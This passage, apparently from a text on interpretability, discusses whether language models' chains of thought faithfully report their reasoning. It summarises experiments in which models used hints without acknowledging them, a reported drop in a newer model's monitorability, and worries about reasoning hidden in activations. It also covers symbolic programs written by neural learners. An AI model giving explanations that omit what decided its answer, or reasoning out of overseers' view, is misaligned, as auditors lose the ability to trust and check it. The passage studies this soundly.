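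Like rules extracted from a network, a manuscript is a short text that may not match the exact one. The problem may be worse for manuscripts in one respect, because nobody has an equivalent of the rules' fidelity score to measure how much of a manuscript the checked proof supports.

### Reasoning in words

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like a proof in ordinary language, but no checker requires each step to follow from the last. The text has some influence on the answer because the model processes everything it has written so far each time it produces another word. The model may need to write down intermediate results to complete a long calculation. But it can also reach an answer through steps it never writes down.

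When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation was clear and arithmetically correct, but it didn't mention the separate routes that circuit tracing had found for the sum's size and its last digit. The model gave the explanation after its answer, so the example doesn't show whether reasoning written before an answer describes the computation any better.

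Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested that in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was C, and another put the answer in data attached to the question. If a model chose B without the hint and C with it, the hint had presumably changed its answer. They then checked whether the model acknowledged using the hint in its chain of thought, and adjusted the results for answers that would have changed by chance.

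Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate of acknowledgement at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

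This is strong evidence that a chain of thought can leave out something that decided the answer, but weaker evidence that the written steps had no effect, since the model might have weighed them together with the hint. Multiple-choice questions are also a hard test for faithfulness, because a model can answer many of them without writing anything. If a model could solve a problem only by writing out the steps, more of its computation would have to pass through the text. One can test whether the answer depends on a step by changing that step, for example from 6 + 9 = 15 to 6 + 9 = 14, and seeing whether the answer changes. A changed answer would show that the step mattered, but not that the text includes everything else that did.

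The models in that experiment date from early 2025, and newer ones are not necessarily easier to read. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026), OpenAI reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that readers can tell less about its behaviour from its reasoning text. OpenAI based this mainly on tests designed to make the text uninformative, and it found Astra better behaved overall, so the result doesn't mean that Astra's ordinary explanations are usually false. But OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

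Future models could write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) described safety researchers' concern about reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes each word. The researchers worried more about later models, which might reason almost entirely in activations. Readers would then need methods such as circuit tracing or the Jacobian lens to see reasoning that earlier models had to write down.

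### Symbolic output from a neural learner

FunSearch's priority functions are explicit, executable and short enough for the researchers to learn from, although a neural network wrote them. This counts against the claim that people can read a machine's knowledge only if the machine acquired it in symbolic form. The network writes a program that then does the task, so nobody has to recover text from the trained weights. MIPS also made it possible to replace small networks with programs.

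A defender of symbolic learning could fairly argue that program search is symbolic learning. It searches a space of programs and tests each one, as an ILP system does, and it meets Michie's strong criterion because its hypotheses are symbolic. The language model only improves the choice of where to search. If we accept this description, the final product must still be symbolic, but the learner need not be. This requirement is much weaker, and a hospital that already uses language models could meet it.

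To predict which pneumonia patients are in danger, the hospital could have a language model propose small programs, then score them on past records and use the best one. The records still contain the misleading pattern about asthma, so the best program might well lower the predicted risk for asthmatics. But a doctor could find the line responsible and delete it. She would probably miss it if the program had fifty thousand lines, or if the line tested a variable called `x17`.

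The hospital could instead ask the language model about each patient and file the reasons it gives. These reasons would be much more pleasant to read than code, but they might never mention asthma, and the doctor would have no line of code to delete.
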